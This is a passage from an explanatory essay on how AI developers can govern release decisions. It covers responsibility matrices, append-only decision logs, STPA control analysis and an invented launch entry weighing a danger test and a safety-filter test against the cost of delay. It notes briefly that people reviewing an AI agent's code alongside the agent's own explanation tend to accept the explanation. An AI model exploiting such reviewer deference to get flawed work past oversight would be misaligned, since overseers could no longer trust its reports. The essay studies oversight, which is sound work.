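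A matrix for the invented release might look like this:

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for danger | Evaluators | Head of safety | Training team | Chief executive, head of sales |
| Test the filter | Staff who did not build it | Head of safety | The filter's engineers | Chief executive, head of sales |
| Agree a launch date with the customer | Sales team | Head of sales | Head of safety, finance | Training team |
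| Decide whether to launch | Launch manager, who prepares the entry | Chief executive | Heads of safety, research and sales | Board committee |
| Check the conditions after launch | Monitoring team | Head of safety | Customer's account manager | Chief executive, board committee |

If the company had drawn up this table before signing the contract, the sales team would have had to ask the head of safety about the date. A British bank's responsibilities map would name the executive who answers for each area, but this table also identifies the people who must give advice or be told the result.

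A developer should also add a column for who can stop each task, because a governance council that can recommend but not decide is only a committee, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. The same work assigns governance functions to four layers of institutions. It finds that the external layer is accountable for nothing and consulted on nothing, even though it is the final audience for every record. The invented matrix has the same gap because it includes no regulator or outside evaluator.

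People have tried these matrices on AI systems without testing whether they improve decisions. *HADA* (2025), a design for aligning AI agents with human decisions, includes an illustrative matrix for a loan-decision tool. In that matrix, business managers keep ownership of strategy and data scientists have technical responsibility. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) used a blank matrix of roles and development stages to decide where interviewers should ask more questions. *Designing Accountable Systems* acknowledges that such tools are based on little scientific literature.

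A matrix can also describe authority that staff do not have in practice. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found a much weaker safety culture.

### What goes into a decision log?

A decision log is a dated list of decisions, with the evidence, advice and objections considered for each one. For AI releases, each approval should also have expiry conditions, as a safety case does. Staff add to the log but never overwrite earlier entries.

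Engineers who build physical systems often keep a design history file of safety-relevant decisions, as *Unsafe at any AUC* explains. In highly regulated software, such as flight control and medical devices, developers trace each requirement through to the finished product. Most other software companies save every version of their code automatically but record their reasons for changing a goal in scattered documents, if at all. An AI developer could therefore know exactly which model it launched but be unable to find out why it thought the filter was good enough.

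The rule against overwriting matters because people can change a test instead of fixing the problem it found. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. The invented company could do something similar by lowering the filter's target from 990 to 985. There might be a good reason for that, but the log should keep both targets, with the date of the change and the name of the person who made it.

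A log helps investigators after an accident, but it is much less certain that keeping one prevents accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats the benefits of documenting AI systems as an open empirical question. Documents seem most useful when teams use them to work through problems, and least useful when someone fills them in afterwards as a formality. A log also gives internal auditors something specific to test. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking board and committee minutes for any deployment that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern, which auditors can do only if someone recorded the concern.

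### Who controls what, and what do they need to know?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts use her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find such failures in advance. They begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what.

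*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a controller as a person, organisation or algorithm that acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller's picture of the current state of the process is called its "process model". Good control requires a goal, the ability to act, an adequate process model and a way to observe the process. The invented company's chief executive has a goal and can delay the launch, but "below threshold" and "on schedule" give her a poor picture. She needs the interval and the filter result. The head of sales can promise a date without hearing about either test. If an account manager can switch off the filter for one customer, the safety team needs an alert when that happens.

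The analysts next consider how each action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories, and each one fits a possible mistake in this release:

- The controller does not act. For example, nobody orders a delay when the tests call for one.
- The controller acts wrongly, as when the chief executive approves the launch with a condition that is too weak.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, as when the sales team signs a contract before the tests.
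- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. Staff might stop monitoring the filter a week after launch, for instance.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each mistake, including missing or incorrect feedback.

Google has used STPA extensively on its own software. Its engineers describe a 2021 outage in an article for USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's automated programs reduces the computing allowance of services that seem to need less than they have. It received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated an allowance that was far too small. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect. Expiry conditions can fail in the same way. If the invented company's approval lapses when engineers retrain the model, someone has to be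 told about the retraining.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) draws on five years of applying STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems at Google. It reports that STPA found hundreds of possible failures in some of the company's most complex systems before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took only weeks of an engineer's time. This record is substantial, but it comes from enthusiasts for the method and concerns software reliability, not decisions about dangerous models. Google is also adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

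The closest precedent for a release decision comes from NASA. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) analysed the independent technical authority that NASA introduced after the loss of *Columbia*. They considered four ways the authority could fail: approving something unsafe, blocking something safe, taking too long, or making good decisions that had too little effect on the shuttle. They derived a list of 250 risks from these four failures.

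They then ran 200 simulations, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, the authority's influence rose quickly and then collapsed. An accumulation of waivers was a late warning, because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation was an earlier one. An AI developer might therefore learn more from counting unanswered objections and overdue checks than from counting exceptions to its rules. The results do not predict how often such a body would succeed, since they depend on what Dulac and colleagues assumed about NASA.

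Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier developer pieced together from public documents. They found that several important powers had no named holder, including the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents identified someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could scale it back. Real companies may have assigned these powers privately, and other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. The invented company can easily avoid this gap by naming both the person who approves the model and the person who can withdraw it.

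An AI developer could have safety, capability and commercial staff map the system together, then leave the full analysis to specialists. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers asked participants only to map the system because System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is so complex. The researchers later used the map in a full analysis.

### The single entry

In the hypothetical company, the launch manager assembles the entry, but each team writes and signs its own part. The entry begins with the evidence, which links to longer documents such as the safety case.

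| Part | Invented entry for 24 February |
|---|---|
| Danger test | The model answered 138 of 300 questions (46%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 52%). The threshold is 50%. We cannot rule out that the model has reached it. Signed: Piotr Wolny, lead evaluator |
| Filter test | The filter stopped 985 of 1,000 attacks. The target is 990. Signed: head of safety |
| Cost of delay | $2 million a day, by finance's estimate. The contract fixes the launch for 1 March. Signed: head of sales |
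| Advice | Head of safety: delay until the filter meets its target. Head of research: launch on 1 March, because the score is below the threshold. Head of sales: launch on 1 March with biology answers switched off. |
| Objection | Wolny: ten days is enough to repair the filter but not to find out how dangerous the model is. Wait 25 days for 900 more questions. Not withdrawn. |
| Decision | Delay the launch by 10 days, to 11 March, at a cost of $20 million. Decider: Ruth Halloran, chief executive |
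| Reply to the objection | Halloran: we will assume that the model has reached the threshold, so the launch depends on the filter. The extra questions will continue after launch. |
| Conditions | The filter stops at least 990 of 1,000 new attacks. The version on sale is the version tested. No customer gets unfiltered access. If any condition fails, there is no launch without a new entry. |
| What reopens the decision | Further training; a reliable way round the filter; a contract that changes who has access; a score above 52% when the extra questions are in. The head of safety gets an alert for each and can withdraw the model at once. |
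| Later check | The head of safety reports to the board committee on 25 March. The approval expires on 9 June. |

The second filter test has to use new attacks. Otherwise, engineers could block the 15 attacks that succeeded in the first test and pass without making the filter much stronger. The company can check that it is selling the version it tested by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints, a test that Gomez and colleagues suggest for auditors.

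Wolny's objection is serious. Adding 900 questions would bring the total to 1,200 and halve the width of the interval. If the score stayed at 46 per cent, the interval would run from about 43 to 49 per cent, and the safety team could agree that the model was below the threshold, as far as this test can show. But 25 days would cost $50 million. Halloran's choice is reasonable if the filter is the main protection, though the filter would not help if someone stole the model and ran it without one.

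The entry cannot show whether safety is worth $20 million in this case. Counting only money, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 2 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 points. Neither test can measure such a change, so Halloran has to use her judgement. The entry records that she made this judgement knowing about the uncertainty.

### Leaks, lawsuits, paperwork and false agreement

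A single account would be valuable to a thief because it would contain successful attacks, contract terms and internal disagreements. The best safeguard is to give people access only to the parts they need. Gomez and colleagues propose ordinary access to governance documents for most auditors, and a "clean room" for the most sensitive technical material. A clean room has no connection to outside networks, and nobody can export data from it. At the invented company, everyone involved in the launch would see that 15 attacks had succeeded, but only a few people would see how the attacks worked. For readers outside the company, Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. The test results and conditions must stay in the part that all three functions can read, or the sales team will again know only that the launch is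 on schedule.

Legal discovery is a harder problem, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal documents. A tester who thinks a launch is reckless may therefore write only that "some concerns remain". Managers may also want to send every safety finding through the lawyers, which *Unsafe at any AUC* lists among the symptoms of a company that suppresses bad news. The paper points instead to protected-reporting systems in aviation and medicine, which make it safer for individuals to report hazards. Lawmakers could protect AI staff who record an objection while still letting courts see the company's decision.

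Until they do, the company can ask for statements specific enough to check. A statement such as "The filter stopped 985 attacks, the target is 990, and I advise a delay" is useful to Halloran and fairly safe to read out in court. Having no log would not keep the disagreement secret, because employees also discuss these matters in emails and chat messages, which the other side can usually demand too. Some staff would probably still write less frankly, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much.

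Paperwork can do damage when work is urgent. The *Columbia* board criticised deference to layered, cumbersome regulations at the expense of the fundamentals of safety, and Dulac and colleagues treated slow decisions as a danger in themselves. The invented company should therefore let authorised staff stop a run or withdraw a model before writing the entry, but require an entry before any launch or restart. It should also keep routine changes out of the log, since many irrelevant documents can hide the few that matter.

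Halloran could approve an urgent launch, such as a repair to a security flaw, with a two-line entry, as long as she completed the full one within a week. Google's reliability engineers have a similar exception. They agree in advance how much a service may fail, and delay new features if it exceeds that limit. Senior managers can often override the delay, but they must hold a formal review afterwards, a requirement meant to discourage overrides.

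One shared document may also encourage people to agree on wording that hides their differences, such as "minor concerns, now addressed". Separately signed sections make this harder, because nobody can edit another team's evidence or objection. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* mentions a version of the RACI chart that adds a verifier and a signatory, which would suit this kind of entry.

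The invented entry begins with the test results so that directors don't read a summary of the release first. Carlucci and colleagues warn that people who review an AI agent's code alongside the agent's explanation tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Directors who start with a summary could easily make the same mistake.

Appointing an official dissenter is a poor substitute for real objections. In experiments, devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a formality. It would be better to have each person who did the work sign either an objection or a statement that they have none.
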